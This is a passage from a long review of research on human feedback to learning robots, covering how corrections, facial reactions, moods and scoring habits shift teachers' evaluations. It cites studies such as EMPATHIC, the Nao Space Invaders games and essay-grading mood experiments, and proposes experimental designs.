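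Late corrections were common. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* included only 876 corrections, about a quarter of the total, because it excluded those made in the last 10% of the movement.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people's decisions depend on the arm's path so far as well as its current state. That is plausible, but their main comparison doesn't test it, because both networks had access to the whole path. The work on temporal preferences comes closer to a test. Its models estimated how good the arm's behaviour was at each moment and used the recent estimates to forecast the next correction. Shuffling the estimates made the forecasts worse for five of the six models. But shuffling also hides which estimate is the latest, so the current moment's importance could alone explain the worse forecasts. A clearer test would shuffle all the estimates except the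 latest.

Both papers also look at history within a single movement, and none of the seven features records how often the arm had succeeded before. If people do correct a more competent arm sooner, a robot that doesn't account for its past success could misinterpret an early correction as a sign that it has the wrong target, when the person just expects better performance.

### Evaluating or instructing after an error

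*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024) let people choose how to respond to a robot arm, whereas in the colour-matching task they had to take hold of the arm to object. Participants watched six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm making a salad. In two, the arm correctly added lettuce or tomatoes. In the others, it poured from an empty cup, failed to grip the tomatoes, spilled onion outside the bowl or added dishwasher pods. The order of the videos varied between participants.

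In a forced-choice version, 32 people could respond to each video by evaluating the arm as good or bad or by giving it a movement instruction, such as "move to left" or "close gripper". Another 30 people typed whatever feedback they liked. Everyone also marked the segment of the video that their feedback was about.

| Effect of an error, compared with a success | Forced choice (32 people) | Free text (30 people) |
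|---|---|---|
| Length of the judged segment | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p = 0.043) |
| Content of the feedback | More instructing, less evaluating (p < 0.001) | More words (p < 0.001) |
| Teaching time | Longer (p < 0.001) | No reliable difference (p = 0.672) |

In the forced-choice version, worse ratings of the arm's performance also went with shorter segments (rank correlation −0.29) and slightly longer teaching times (0.14). In the free-text version, the data favoured no effect on teaching time by about five to one. One possible reason is that people writing freely also found things to improve in the successes; one thought the arm should have started with the tomatoes.

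The segments may be shorter because dropping an onion happens at a particular moment, whereas a successful pour depends on the whole movement. A learner that always applies a score to the same number of past seconds will blame too much of the movement after an error or credit too little of it after a success.

The dishwasher pod error was an exception to the preference for instructing. People rated it the most severe of the four errors, yet they used good-or-bad evaluations for it more often than for the others. One participant explained that the problem was "not about movements" but about the robot not knowing a concept. So the choice between instructing and evaluating depends partly on whether the available instructions can fix the error, and a different set of buttons might have produced a different pattern.

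A few people who wrote feedback in their own words encouraged the arm after it failed to pick up the tomatoes, with remarks such as "you'll get it next time". A learner that treats all friendly comments as approval would count these remarks as praise for the failure.

### The evaluations that remain

If teachers switch to instructing after errors, most of their remaining evaluations are of successes. Suppose an arm tries to pour onion into a bowl 100 times and succeeds 50 times. The teacher evaluates 40 of the successes and 15 of the failures, and gives instructions for the rest. Her evaluations are 73% positive, although the arm succeeds only half the time. Every evaluation is accurate, so this isn't positive bias.

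This misleads a learner only if its description of the state and action doesn't distinguish good pours from bad ones. In that case, the robot will average 40 scores of +1 and 15 of −1 and predict +0.45, whereas the average would have been 0 if the teacher had evaluated every pour. If the description does distinguish them, a method such as TAMER will still learn to predict +1 for good pours and −1 for bad ones, but it will learn about the bad ones more slowly.

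The robot can recover some of the missing criticism by treating an instruction as weak evidence that something went wrong. The evidence is weak because people sometimes give instructions after a success too. The negative evaluations that remain may also be unrepresentative, with too many errors like the dishwasher pods and too few gripper slips.

The same selection can't explain the praise in the first Sophie experiment, because those teachers had no separate way to give instructions. It could matter in any system that lets people give both evaluation and instructions. Huang and colleagues may have overestimated the effect, because their interface required people to use the same type of feedback throughout a video.

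### Expectations, workload and the error itself

Huang and colleagues measured how people respond to an error in front of them. Their results don't show whether an earlier error changes what people expect, because the successful and unsuccessful videos showed different behaviour. But since the order of the videos varied, researchers could test this by comparing responses to the lettuce video from people who had just seen the pods with those from people who had just seen the tomatoes go in.

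The 2025 study of corrections comes closer to separating the two, because some of each arm's attempts were planned to succeed. People interrupted more of these attempts when the strong arm made them, so an error in the current movement can't be the reason. Frustration is also an unlikely reason, since it should have made people quicker to interrupt the arm that kept failing.

Workload is harder to rule out. People made about 47 corrections each with the weak arm and 18 with the strong one. Someone who expects to step in may let the arm carry the shape most of the way and then finish the job herself, because this is less work. She would then correct the weak arm late, but not because she was giving it the benefit of the doubt. Participants might also have stopped trying so hard because the arm was supposedly learning from them but never got better. Wang and colleagues gave participants questionnaires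 about workload and trust but didn't use the answers to test these explanations.

They do cite a 2010 experiment by Paepcke and Takayama, in which people who were led to expect less of a robot were less disappointed and more positive about it. This supports the idea that people are lenient towards a weak robot, but the experiment concerned their general opinion of a robot, not the feedback they give while teaching one.

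People also arrive with expectations. Fischer and Saunders (2012), in *Getting acquainted with a developing robot*, had eight people talk to a humanoid robot in five sessions. Between sessions, the researchers trained the robot on what that person had said to it, so its knowledge grew. The eight people differed considerably, but they all responded to the robot's replies and growing language abilities in comparable ways. This fits the idea that people adjust their first expectations as they gain experience. But the robot's ability and people's familiarity with it increased together, and the study had no second group whose robot stayed the same, so it can't separate the two effects. The study also looked at how people spoke to the robot, and people might adapt their speech without changing how they would score it.

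Researchers could separate expectations from workload by having everyone watch someone else supervise either the strong or the weak arm, then take over supervising an arm that makes the same movements for both groups. Nobody would be tired from making corrections, so any difference in when the groups stepped in would have to come from what they had seen. Asking people to predict the outcome and quickly rate their annoyance before each attempt would help show whether they were acting on expectations or feelings.

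## A video game and a photo session: facial reactions that fade

A teacher's feelings can provide feedback through her face or change the feedback she gives by pressing a button. She may smile when a robot arm sets a cup down safely, and a robot with a camera can treat the smile as feedback. If she is in a bad mood, she may press the "bad" button after a placement she would normally accept. A robot that learns from smiles needs people to react to the same behaviour with roughly the same expression each time, and recordings of people with robots suggest that they may not.

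Facial expressions are attractive as feedback because people react to a robot whether or not they mean to teach it, and because they press feedback buttons less as training goes on. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues had museum visitors train a video game character. The visitors pressed the feedback keys more and more at first and then much less. Earlier TAMER studies had found a similar decline, which was one reason Li and colleagues turned to faces. Facial expressions can make up for the missing key presses only if people's faces keep reacting after they stop pressing.

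### From a face to a reward

A robot that learns from faces usually works in three steps:

1. A camera films the teacher, often at 20 or 30 frames a second.
2. Software finds her face in each frame and measures its movements. Many systems measure facial action units, which are coded movements of parts of the face. One unit is the lip corners pulling up, as in a smile, and another is the outer eyebrows rising. The software gives each unit a strength.
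3. A model turns the pattern of movements over a second or more into something the robot can learn from, such as a reward.

In *Robot Learning from Feedback*, Broekens describes the simplest rule for the last step, which is to count a positive expression as a reward and a negative one as a punishment. He tried this in 2007. A person watched a simulated robot learn a task, and the system added a fixed number for her expression to the reward the task already gave. She wore nine stickers on her face to help the camera read it. According to Li and colleagues, the robot learned significantly faster than one without this feedback. But the other robot received no human feedback, so feedback given through a pair of buttons might have helped just as much.

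Broekens warns that human feedback can be about the robot's next action, as the rewards people gave Sophie sometimes were. A teacher may smile because she sees that the arm is about to do well, or for a reason that has nothing to do with the robot.

### Learning the rule from people's reactions

Cui, Zhang and colleagues learned the rule from recordings instead of fixing it in advance (*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, 2020). Seventeen people watched a simulated bus drive around a grid. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. To give people a reason to care, the researchers paid them in proportion to the bus's earnings. They told participants that their reactions were being recorded for research, but didn't ask them to teach the bus.

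Six of the researchers first tried the model's task themselves. Each watched recordings of every participant's face alongside the game, with coloured shapes hiding what the objects were, and ranked the three kinds of object by value. They measured accuracy with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of objects is in the right order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 on average for guessing. The six averaged 0.21, or about 60% of pairs in the right order. The best scored 0.57, or about 78%, and was the only one reliably better than chance after correction for multiple tests, while one did worse than guessing. The faces therefore contained some information about the rewards, but most of the six had trouble extracting it.

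Cui and colleagues then trained a neural network on the action units and head movements from just before to just after each event, since people can react late or in anticipation. The network gives a probability for each of the three rewards. Its input doesn't include the robot's state or action, so it can be used on a different task.

A single face is weak evidence, but the evidence can add up. Suppose the bus repeatedly hits purple objects, and each time the network gives a 50% probability to +6, 30% to −1 and 20% to −5. If the three values were equally likely at the start, then after three such reactions the probability that purple is worth +6 is:

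0.5³ / (0.5³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³) = 0.125 / 0.16 ≈ 78%

On episodes kept out of training, the network ranked the objects better than chance (p = 0.0024). In a live test with ten new people, the bus used their facial reactions to update the probabilities it assigned to possible rewards, and drove accordingly. It did better than a bus driving at random in nine of the ten sessions, though random driving is a weak baseline. In seven sessions, it ended up assigning the highest probability to rewards that lead to the best driving.

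Fourteen of the original participants also watched a physical robot sort objects, where it was supposed to put only aluminium cans in the recycling bin. Cui and colleagues used the network trained on the bus task to rate how positive people's faces were. They ranked eight robot movements by average rating, and this ranking correlated with the true one (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). This is good evidence that some facial reactions carry over between tasks. But the ranking pooled reactions from several people who had all helped to train the network, and a robot in a home may have to rely on the reactions of one person it has never seen before.

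Like TAMER, this version of EMPATHIC is static. It assumes that a given reward produces the same mix of faces whenever it occurs. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out changes in what people expect from the robot. Suppose people stop smiling at passengers after the first few, and the network gives each blank look a 40% probability of meaning −1 and a 30% probability of meaning +6. The model combines weak evidence by multiplying these probabilities, so a repeated error compounds, and ten blank looks make −1 about 18 times as likely relative to +6 as it was before.

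### Faces at a science museum

In the much larger museum study by Li and colleagues, 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, used TAMER to train a character in a version of Super Mario Bros. They sat in the same room in groups of up to four, usually family or friends, and each trained their own character for up to 15 minutes. The researchers kept the data from 498 of them.

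The researchers randomly assigned people to four conditions. In two, they told people that both their facial expressions and their key presses would train the character, though only the key presses did. In two, people could see how their character ranked against others in their group. The researchers then trained a neural network to tell from a two-second clip of someone's face, centred on a key press, whether the person had pressed the positive or the negative key. They always tested it on people whose clips it hadn't trained on.

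| Condition | Accuracy from faces | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% | 50% |
| Told that expressions count | 70% | 51% |
| Competition | 73% | 50% |
| Competition, and told that expressions count | 78% | 51% |

Facial expressions predicted the key press better than chance in every condition, but accuracy also depended on circumstances unrelated to the character's behaviour. People moved their mouths more when they thought their expressions counted, and competition increased movement across almost the whole face. A robot that learned to read someone's face during a family contest might misread the same person when they are alone.

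Li and colleagues also tested whether the characters could learn from the predictions. They retrained each character on the recorded sessions, replacing every key press with the network's prediction. In the first three conditions, the characters did only a little better than with random feedback. In the fourth, they scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 for feedback that always had the right sign.

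Even that result makes the method look better than it is, because the system used the key presses to decide when to read the face. A robot relying on a camera alone would also have to work out whether the person was reacting to it at all. And people's faces may be easier to read while they are deliberately pressing keys than after they have stopped, which is when the robot would most need to read them.

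The size of the feedback mattered too. After a while, many visitors began teaching extra behaviours such as collecting mushrooms, and their characters' scores fell. Characters that learned from the original key presses, which carried different weights, later recovered, but those that learned only whether each press was positive or negative did not, even when every sign was correct. Li and colleagues suggest using facial expressions to predict the strength of feedback as well as its sign. Fading expressions would then be a bigger problem if the person's opinion stayed the same.

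### Six games with Nao

In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) looked for such a change in two sets of recordings. In the first, 72 people each played six games of Space Invaders alongside a small humanoid robot called Nao. Each player mostly shot the enemies on one side of the screen, but in some games the robot's spaceship crossed over to help. The researchers asked people to help the robot become a better teammate, and they could press one key to praise it and another to criticise it.

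A fuller account of the game appears in Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, her doctoral dissertation. The robot followed a fixed plan:

| Games | Visits to the person's side | What the robot said about helping or feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | None | Nothing |
| 3 and 4 | Three per game | Announced the first visit and gave one reminder to give feedback |
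| 5 and 6 | One per game, after it had cleared its own side | Nothing |

To measure expressiveness, Candon and colleagues added up the strengths of all the facial action units and averaged the total over each visit. Participants were more expressive during each of the six visits in games 3 and 4 than during either visit in games 5 and 6. They were also more expressive during the first visit in game 3 than during the last one in game 4. The researchers conclude that people reacted differently to similar events depending on when in the session these occurred.

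The events weren't very similar, though. In games 3 and 4, the robot left its own enemies to help in the middle of the game. In games 5 and 6, it came only when it had nothing else to shoot, which may have seemed less generous or less useful. Everyone played the games in the same order, so the robot's strategy changed as people gained experience with it. The researchers could have separated the effects of strategy and experience if half the players had seen the late visits first.

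The robot's speech is another possible cause of the drop. Some people talked during the games, and talking moves the face, so a person who answered the robot's announcement would have looked more expressive whatever she thought of its help. This can't easily explain the whole drop, because people were also more expressive during the second and third visits, which had no announcement, than in the later games. But it weakens the comparison between the first visit in game 3, which had an announcement, and the last visit in game 4, which didn't. That comparison would otherwise be the best evidence, because the robot's strategy was the same in both games. Comparing the first visits of the two games would be fairer, but Candon and colleagues don't report a reliable drop there.

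It is also unclear what a drop in expressiveness means for evaluation. Smiles and frowns both raise the total, so a person who stops smiling and a person who stops frowning can show the same fall, although one has become less pleased and the other less annoyed. The recordings include people's praise and criticism from the keyboard, but the analysis of change over time covers only their faces, so it doesn't show that anyone would have scored the later visits differently.

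### Twenty-four actions and six photographs

The second set of recordings avoids some of these problems. Forty people sat in front of Shutter, a robot with a screen for a face and a camera on its head, while it took six photographs of them. Before each photograph, it performed four actions, such as telling a joke, asking the person to smile or turning its face away. It chose the actions partly at random and never performed the same one twice in a row, so the later actions shouldn't have been consistently duller than the earlier ones.

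Candon and colleagues fitted a straight line to people's expressiveness over the 24 actions. The line sloped downwards whether they used the average, median, maximum or variation within each action. All four slopes were statistically significant but slight, and the correlations were low.

With 40 people and 24 actions, even a tiny trend can be statistically significant. If the analysis treated all 960 combinations as separate observations, a correlation of about −0.06 would be significant, though it would explain less than half a percent of the variation. Observations from the same person also aren't independent. So the data support a small average decline but are little help in predicting how any one person's face would change.

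Expressiveness went up within each series of four actions. Candon and colleagues take the two results together to mean that people became more expressive during each short task but less expressive over the session. The rise may simply be due to people expecting a photograph and getting ready to smile.

If so, these faces reflected what was about to happen more than what the robot had just done. A robot that treated smiles as rewards would give extra credit to whichever action came last before the photograph. With a random order, this credit would spread across the actions in the long run, but a robot that always ended with the same joke would overrate that joke.

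The recordings come to about four minutes per person, but the session took between 45 minutes and an hour. People also had to rate the robot's actions and answer questions, so they may have got tired of the study more than of the robot.

### Faces and prediction errors

One theory predicts that reactions fade as people learn what to expect. Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, argue that emotions are forms of temporal-difference error, the quantity in square brackets in the update rule that Sophie used to learn. This error is what an action seems to be worth after the learner sees the reward and the new situation, minus what the learner expected it to be worth. In the theory, a positive error is joy and a negative one is distress. Hope and fear are errors that the learner anticipates by imagining what may happen.

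An expected reward therefore produces little joy. In a simulated 10-by-10 maze, the errors shrank as the learner got used to finding the goal, although the goal's value stayed the same. Broekens and Chetouani point out that people's enjoyment of a joke also fades with repetition. But their position paper is mainly about how robots could express emotions to show how their learning is going. They didn't test the theory on people watching robots, and they leave open how closely an expression should follow the size of the error.

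Applying the theory to the Nao games is an interpretation, which Candon and colleagues don't make. It can still give a rough prediction. Suppose a person expects no help at first, a visit is worth 10 to her, and each visit moves her expectation 30% of the way towards 10. Her errors would be:

| | First visit | Second visit | Third visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 3 | 10 | 7 | 4.9 |
| Game 4 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
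| Game 5 | 1.2 | – | – |
| Game 6 | 0.8 | – | – |

On these numbers, the biggest drop should come within game 3, with hardly any between games 4 and 5. Candon and colleagues don't report a reliable drop within game 3, but they found a clear one between games 4 and 5, when the robot changed its strategy. The new strategy should also have been a surprise, because someone used to three visits would have waited in vain for most of game 5. The pattern fits a change in what the robot did at least as well as a gradual change in what people expected. Faster or slower learning would change the numbers, but steady learning alone wouldn't put the sharpest drop at the change of strategy.

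The photo session fits the theory better, since the theory roughly predicts a slow decline over many varied actions. Habituation would also produce this decline, because it weakens a response to an event that keeps happening, even if the person always knew it was coming. Broekens and Chetouani treat habituation as a consequence of shrinking errors, but repetition could also dull a reaction in some other way. Tiredness could also explain the decline. The rise before each photograph suggests that people weren't simply too tired to move their faces, although they may have saved their effort for the photograph.

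How the robot should correct for fading smiles depends on why they fade. If people are tired, the robot should treat a faint smile late in the session as equal to a broad one earlier. If faces show prediction errors, a faint smile means that the robot did about as well as the person expected. Scaling up late smiles would then be a mistake, because the robot would treat a result the person merely expected as one she was praising. It should instead treat her smile as something like an advantage. Li and colleagues note that the temporal-difference error is, on average, equal to the advantage. This holds when the expectations behind the error are accurate, so a person's face would give the robot a good estimate only if she had a realistic idea of what it usually does.

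## Essay grading and robot teaching: how feelings affect evaluations

To test whether a bad mood makes a teacher mark down behaviour she would normally accept, researchers have to change her mood while keeping the behaviour the same. Psychologists have tried this with essays, because it is easy to give every grader the same essay.

### The same essay in different moods

In 2013, Brackett and colleagues at Yale published two experiments in which people wrote about a happy or an unhappy memory, then all graded the same essay by a middle school student on its creativity, spelling and punctuation, structure, vocabulary and overall quality. The first experiment involved 89 student teachers and the second 56 working teachers, according to *La influencia de las emociones del profesorado no universitario en la evaluación* (Rodríguez-Corrales, Cabello and colleagues, 2017).

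Schwab (2022) reports in *Faculty and Teacher Emotions in Different Contexts* that the working teachers gave higher ratings for creativity, spelling and overall quality after recalling a happy memory. The Yale group's summary for educators, ASCD's *Emotions Matter* (2015), puts the difference at about one full grade. Only 14% of the teachers, about eight people, thought the writing exercise had influenced their ratings, so most had no reason to correct for it.

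The results for the student teachers are less clear. Schwab reports a difference only for creativity, while Rodríguez-Corrales and colleagues report the same three differences as for the working teachers. Both experiments compared happy people with sad ones, so they can't show whether a good mood raised the grades or a bad mood lowered them.

In 1989, Townsend and colleagues had university students watch a film and then grade several short essays by 13- and 14-year-olds about their hopes for the next ten years. Schwab reports that the mood wore off quickly, especially the bad mood, and hardly affected the grades. In one of the few reliable differences, the bad-mood group gave the first essay a better grade, not a worse one. Schwab implies that this group's film was about Auschwitz. That may have made a teenager's hopes more touching, though this is a guess.

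Rodríguez-Corrales and colleagues ran a larger test with 200 Spanish schoolteachers. They randomly assigned each teacher to a film clip of about two and a half minutes, which was funny, sad, meant to cause anger, or just a pattern of coloured bars. The teachers then rated the same 141-word student text on eight criteria. Their ratings differed between groups on four of these:

| Average rating | Funny clip | Sad clip | Anger clip | Coloured bars |
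|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Original | 6.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Imaginative | 6.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Moving | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

The type of clip explained 4% to 7% of the variation in these ratings. The gap between the funny and anger clips was a little under 0.6 standard deviations on each criterion, a moderate effect. Ratings for clarity, coherence, beauty and description did not differ reliably.

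According to the paper's abstract, joyful teachers rated the text more highly than both sad and angry ones. But in the follow-up comparisons, the joyful group differed reliably only from the angry group. Its ratings were also much the same as those of people who had watched coloured bars. So the anger clip seems to have lowered ratings, but there is little sign that the funny clip raised them.

This only partly supports the Yale result, which was a difference between happy and sad teachers. But the joyful group gave higher average ratings than the sad group on all eight criteria, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. Some of the apparent effects of the anger clip may also be due to chance, because the experiment compared ratings on eight criteria. Only the difference in creativity ratings would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

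Anger may not have been responsible, either. The clip showed police shooting at demonstrators in South Africa, many of them children. On a scale from 0 to 8, teachers who watched it rated their sadness at 6.5 and contempt at 6.3, but anger at only 4.8. A student's text may also seem less moving right after footage of a massacre, even to someone whose mood hasn't changed.

### Feelings that come from the work itself

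A mood induced by a film or a memory can fade within minutes, so Schwab used hard-to-read handwriting, which keeps graders annoyed for as long as they are reading. She had 73 student teachers each grade two essays of similar quality, one in neat handwriting and one in messy but legible handwriting. She varied which essay was neat and which came first.

The neat essay got about a third of a grade more. People also reported less anger and more enjoyment while grading it. Schwab estimated how much of the difference in grades went through anger by multiplying two effects:

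0.58 points less anger × 0.76 of a grade per point of anger = 0.44 of a grade

The same calculation for enjoyment gives 0.50 × 0.52 = 0.26. Boredom made no difference, since the messy essay wasn't noticeably more boring.

These figures don't prove that anger lowered the grades. People reported their feelings after choosing a grade, so some may have felt angry because they thought the essay was bad. The estimate for anger is also larger than the entire 0.32 difference it was meant to explain. When Schwab put all three feelings into one calculation, together they still accounted for the effect of handwriting, but she couldn't reliably separate their contributions.

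Boredom did go with lower marks in a longer task. In *Off the mark* (Erturk, Van Tilburg and Igou, 2022), 100 people each marked ten short essays in random order and reported how bored they were after each one. The researchers had planted up to nine mistakes in each essay. Each extra mistake lowered an essay's score by about 2.7 marks out of 100, or 3.5 if people had a marking guide. Each extra point of boredom on a seven-point scale went with a loss of about 2.8 marks, roughly the same as one extra mistake. The marking guide didn't reliably reduce the effect of boredom.

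Boredom rose by about 0.09 points per essay. The researchers estimated that boredom would therefore lower the tenth essay's mark by about 2.3 compared with the first. But among equally bored people, marks tended to rise by about 0.36 per essay, enough to cancel the loss, though this trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The study therefore suggests that bored people give lower marks, but not that marks fall over a session. An essay full of mistakes may also be more boring to read, in which case its low quality would explain both the boredom and the low mark.

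Professional raters' evaluations also vary with their feelings. In a 2017 paper, Floman and colleagues reported two studies based on about 5,000 video recordings of classroom interactions. The same rater tended to rate the quality of a classroom more favourably when she felt more positive, despite training, a certification test and regular meetings to keep standards consistent. Comparing raters with themselves rules out the explanation that cheerful people are simply more generous, but watching a good lesson may have improved the rater's mood.

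These studies make it likely that feelings can change evaluations of the same work, by anything from no noticeable amount to about a grade. The best evidence comes from the experiments that randomly assigned moods, but their results differ on which feelings matter. The studies of handwriting, boredom and classrooms are closer to ordinary working conditions, but they make it harder to tell whether the feeling caused the score.

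### How a mood could change a score

One explanation is that people treat their mood as information. A grader judges an essay partly by how she feels while reading it, and mistakes a feeling left over from something else for a reaction to the essay. Erturk and colleagues trace this idea to work from 1983. This explanation predicts that mood will matter most when there is no clear standard to apply, and that it will matter less if people realise where their mood came from. The ratings of creativity and originality in the Spanish experiment fit the first prediction better than the Yale teachers' ratings of spelling do. However, a teacher who likes an essay overall may be generous about its spelling too.

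A second explanation, described by Rodríguez-Corrales and colleagues, is that teachers in a good mood remember good events more easily, and teachers in a bad mood remember bad ones. The graders in these experiments had no history with the student, so they could only remember other essays or other students. Someone who has taught a robot for an hour can remember many of its successes and failures.

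A bad mood could make a robot arm's teacher more generous if she scores by the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the arm's usual behaviour. Suppose a cup placement is worth 4 and the arm's usual behaviour is worth 5. In a neutral mood, she gives the placement −1. In a bad mood, she remembers mostly spills and thinks the usual behaviour is worth 3, so the arm seems to have improved and she gives the same placement +1. If she instead judges the arm by a fixed standard, remembering spills may make her more suspicious of the placement and lower her score.

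A third explanation is that people in certain moods think less carefully. In one version, this is because a mood takes up mental capacity. *Affective Ingredients*, a review of research on how feelings affect thinking, reports that this version has gone out of favour. Good moods might not reduce capacity and could even increase it, and both good and bad moods can help or hinder thinking, depending on the context. According to other theories, people avoid effort that might spoil a good mood.

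Careless grading should make scores less sensitive to real differences, not shift them all in the same direction. Good work would get too little credit and bad work too much. An experiment with a single average essay can't show whether the gap between good and bad work has narrowed. Erturk and colleagues' planted mistakes would allow a better test. If boredom makes graders careless, they should deduct fewer marks for each extra mistake when they are bored. If boredom just makes them harsher, they should deduct the same amount for each extra mistake but give lower marks overall.

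### What robots do to their teachers' feelings

None of the robot experiments described so far put teachers into different moods before asking them to score the same behaviour. Some came close by changing the robot's behaviour. A weak robot arm may frustrate its teacher more than a strong one, but it also gives her different behaviour to correct, so it is hard to separate her frustration from her judgement.

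A robot can also affect its teacher's feelings through what it says, even when its behavior stays the same. Candon, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback in Continuous Human-Robot Collaboration*, where people played six games of Space Invaders with Nao. For about half of the 71 participants, the robot spoke about itself, and in its reminders during the third and fourth games it asked for feedback "so I am a better player". For the rest, it spoke about the team and asked for feedback "so we are a better team".

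| Average agreement, from 1 to 7 | Robot said "I" | Robot said "we" |
|---|---|---|
| I liked the robot's behaviour | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| The robot was proficient | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The robot was annoying | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| I could give helpful feedback | 4.9 | 5.7 |

People felt better about the robot and about giving feedback when it said "we". But the wording didn't reliably change how often they pressed the keys, either over whole games or in the seconds after the reminder. So feeling better about a robot doesn't necessarily make people give it more feedback.

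The proficiency ratings come closest to showing that feelings change evaluations of the same behaviour, since the robot followed the same strategy in both groups. But a robot that asks for help to become "a better player" implies that it isn't very good yet, and people may have rated it lower for that simpler reason, whatever they felt about it.

The keyboard scores would be a better test. Across all the games, 83.5% of the feedback was praise, but Candon and colleagues compared only the amount of feedback between the two groups. They could use their existing data to check whether people who heard "we" also gave a higher proportion of praise. If so, that would be evidence that changing the wording can alter scores as well as opinions.

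The timing of the reminder briefly changed how much feedback people gave. Half of the participants heard it just before Nao crossed the screen to help them, and the others heard it after Nao had gone back to its own side. In the ten seconds after the reminder, the first group gave feedback at a rate of 22 key presses a minute and the second group at a rate of 12. The reminder itself seems to have mattered, because the second group, who hadn't yet heard it, were pressing at a rate of only about 7 a minute when the first group heard it. Over whole games, the timing made no reliable difference.

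People also gave less feedback after the reminder in the fourth game than in the third, so reminders may lose their effect with repetition. The groups with different timings already differed in the first two games, before either heard a reminder. Candon and colleagues adjusted for this using four measures, including how much feedback people gave in the tutorial, but they chose these measures after seeing the difference.

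Feedback that comes in bursts can distort what a robot learns even if every score is fair. If Nao always asks for feedback just before it helps, it will collect many scores for helping and few for playing on its own side, so its estimates for helping will improve quickly while the others stay poor.

There is less evidence on how a robot's appearance and displayed emotions affect evaluations. Candon and colleagues cite an experiment by Rogers and Howard in which an agent's embodiment affected how much people rewarded or punished it in a financial advice task. Embodiment can mean having a physical body at all, so the result doesn't show that people would praise a cute robot more than a plain one. They also cite research in which people found a robot more likeable and trustworthy when it expressed emotions about its group instead of itself. That study measured people's impressions of the robot,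 which might not affect how they score its actions.

Broekens and Chetouani propose that robots display emotion to show how their learning is going, but this could distort the feedback they receive. If a robot arm looks sad after dropping a cup, its teacher can see that it has registered the mistake. But she may also feel sorry for it and score it less harshly next time, and the robot would then learn from her sympathy as if it were approval.

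### From essays to robots

Scoring a robot is like grading an essay in that people often have to turn a general impression into a number. If mood affects that step, it should affect both tasks. But the way the teacher gives the score could make a large difference, because a robot's teacher often has only two buttons.

Suppose an angry mood lowers people's judgements by 0.6 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the funny and anger clips in the Spanish experiment. If half of cheerful teachers would press "good" for a borderline placement, only about 27% of angry teachers would. If 98% of cheerful teachers would accept a placement, about 93% of angry teachers would too. This illustration assumes that judgements follow a bell curve and that an effect found with essays applies in full to robots. It suggests that mood would matter little for obvious successes and failures but could change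 the feedback in many borderline cases.

A robot's teacher also gives many more scores than an essay grader, over a longer time. A mood caused by bad news from home might affect the scores for the first few minutes and then fade, as moods did in the grading experiments. Feelings caused by the robot may last longer because the robot keeps renewing them, much as messy handwriting renews a grader's feelings with every line. A slow or noisy arm could annoy the teacher throughout a session, even if it puts every cup in the right place.

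These feelings may also harm learning more than a mood with an outside cause, because they can follow particular actions instead of lowering every score equally. Suppose a teacher gets annoyed only when the arm spills water, and the arm always fetches a cloth next. She would normally give +0.5 for fetching the cloth, but she gives 0 because she is still annoyed about the spill. This happens after every spill, so the arm learns that fetching a cloth is worthless.

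The essay studies support the idea that feelings can shift a single judgement, but they can't show how such a cycle would develop over a long exchange between a teacher and a robot, because an essay doesn't change in response to its grade. A robot that gets a low score because its teacher is annoyed may try something worse next, which annoys her more, or it may stop doing whatever annoyed her.

### An experiment with identical clips

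A direct test would put people in different moods and have them score the same recorded clips of a robot. The researchers could film a robot arm putting down cups, with some placements clearly good, some clearly bad and many borderline. Each person would come in twice, a week apart, and score the same clips in a new order. The researchers would put each person in a bad mood before one session, chosen at random, and show them something neutral before the other. A second group would have two neutral sessions, to show how much people's scores change anyway. A third could have one cheerful and one neutral session, to show whether good moods raise scores.

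Having each person score the same clips in two different moods removes differences in how strict people are from the comparison. If a score is the sum of the person's usual strictness, the clip's quality, the effect of mood and some noise, subtracting one session's scores from the other's leaves only the mood effect and the noise. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment would need about 350 people split into separate groups, but only about 55 people who score in both moods if each person's two scores correlate at 0.7.

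The mood would have to last, so the researchers could renew it between sets of clips, perhaps with music. They should ask people how they feel before a clip rather than after it, since the clip could change the answer. But asking might make people notice their mood and correct for it, so the researchers should ask some participants only at the end of the session.

The same experiment could help distinguish between the explanations. The researchers could tell half of the people in a bad mood that the music was likely to affect their feelings. If people were treating their mood as information, this should reduce the mood's effect on their scores. Asking everyone to estimate how often the arm had succeeded would show whether a bad mood makes failures easier to remember. If a bad mood makes people careless, the gap between their scores for good and bad placements should narrow.

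To test how feelings caused by the robot affect scores, some participants could first spend ten minutes with a robot arm that kept freezing and needed restarting. They would then score clips of either that arm or a different-looking one. Lower scores for both arms would suggest a general bad mood, while lower scores for only the first would suggest a grudge against that robot or a lower opinion of its reliability. Clips can't show how a robot's learning and its teacher's mood affect each other, so a later experiment would need a live robot. Other people would then score recordings of its behaviour for comparison.

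## Nut assembly and a card game: personality, background and scoring habits

Some teachers score more strictly than others, whatever their mood. A robot that delivers supplies on a hospital ward might get scores from a dozen nurses, and one nurse's −1 may express no more disapproval than another's 0. A short questionnaire that predicted how each nurse scores could help the robot interpret her feedback from the first button press, but only if it covered things that affect how people score.

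### Passers-by rating a robot arm

Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, tested several such things at once. They set up a screen in the atrium of a university building, offered snacks, and recruited 46 passers-by. Each person first answered 28 questions:

| Subject | Number of questions | What they covered |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in robots | 3 | Reliability, safety and relying on robots too much |
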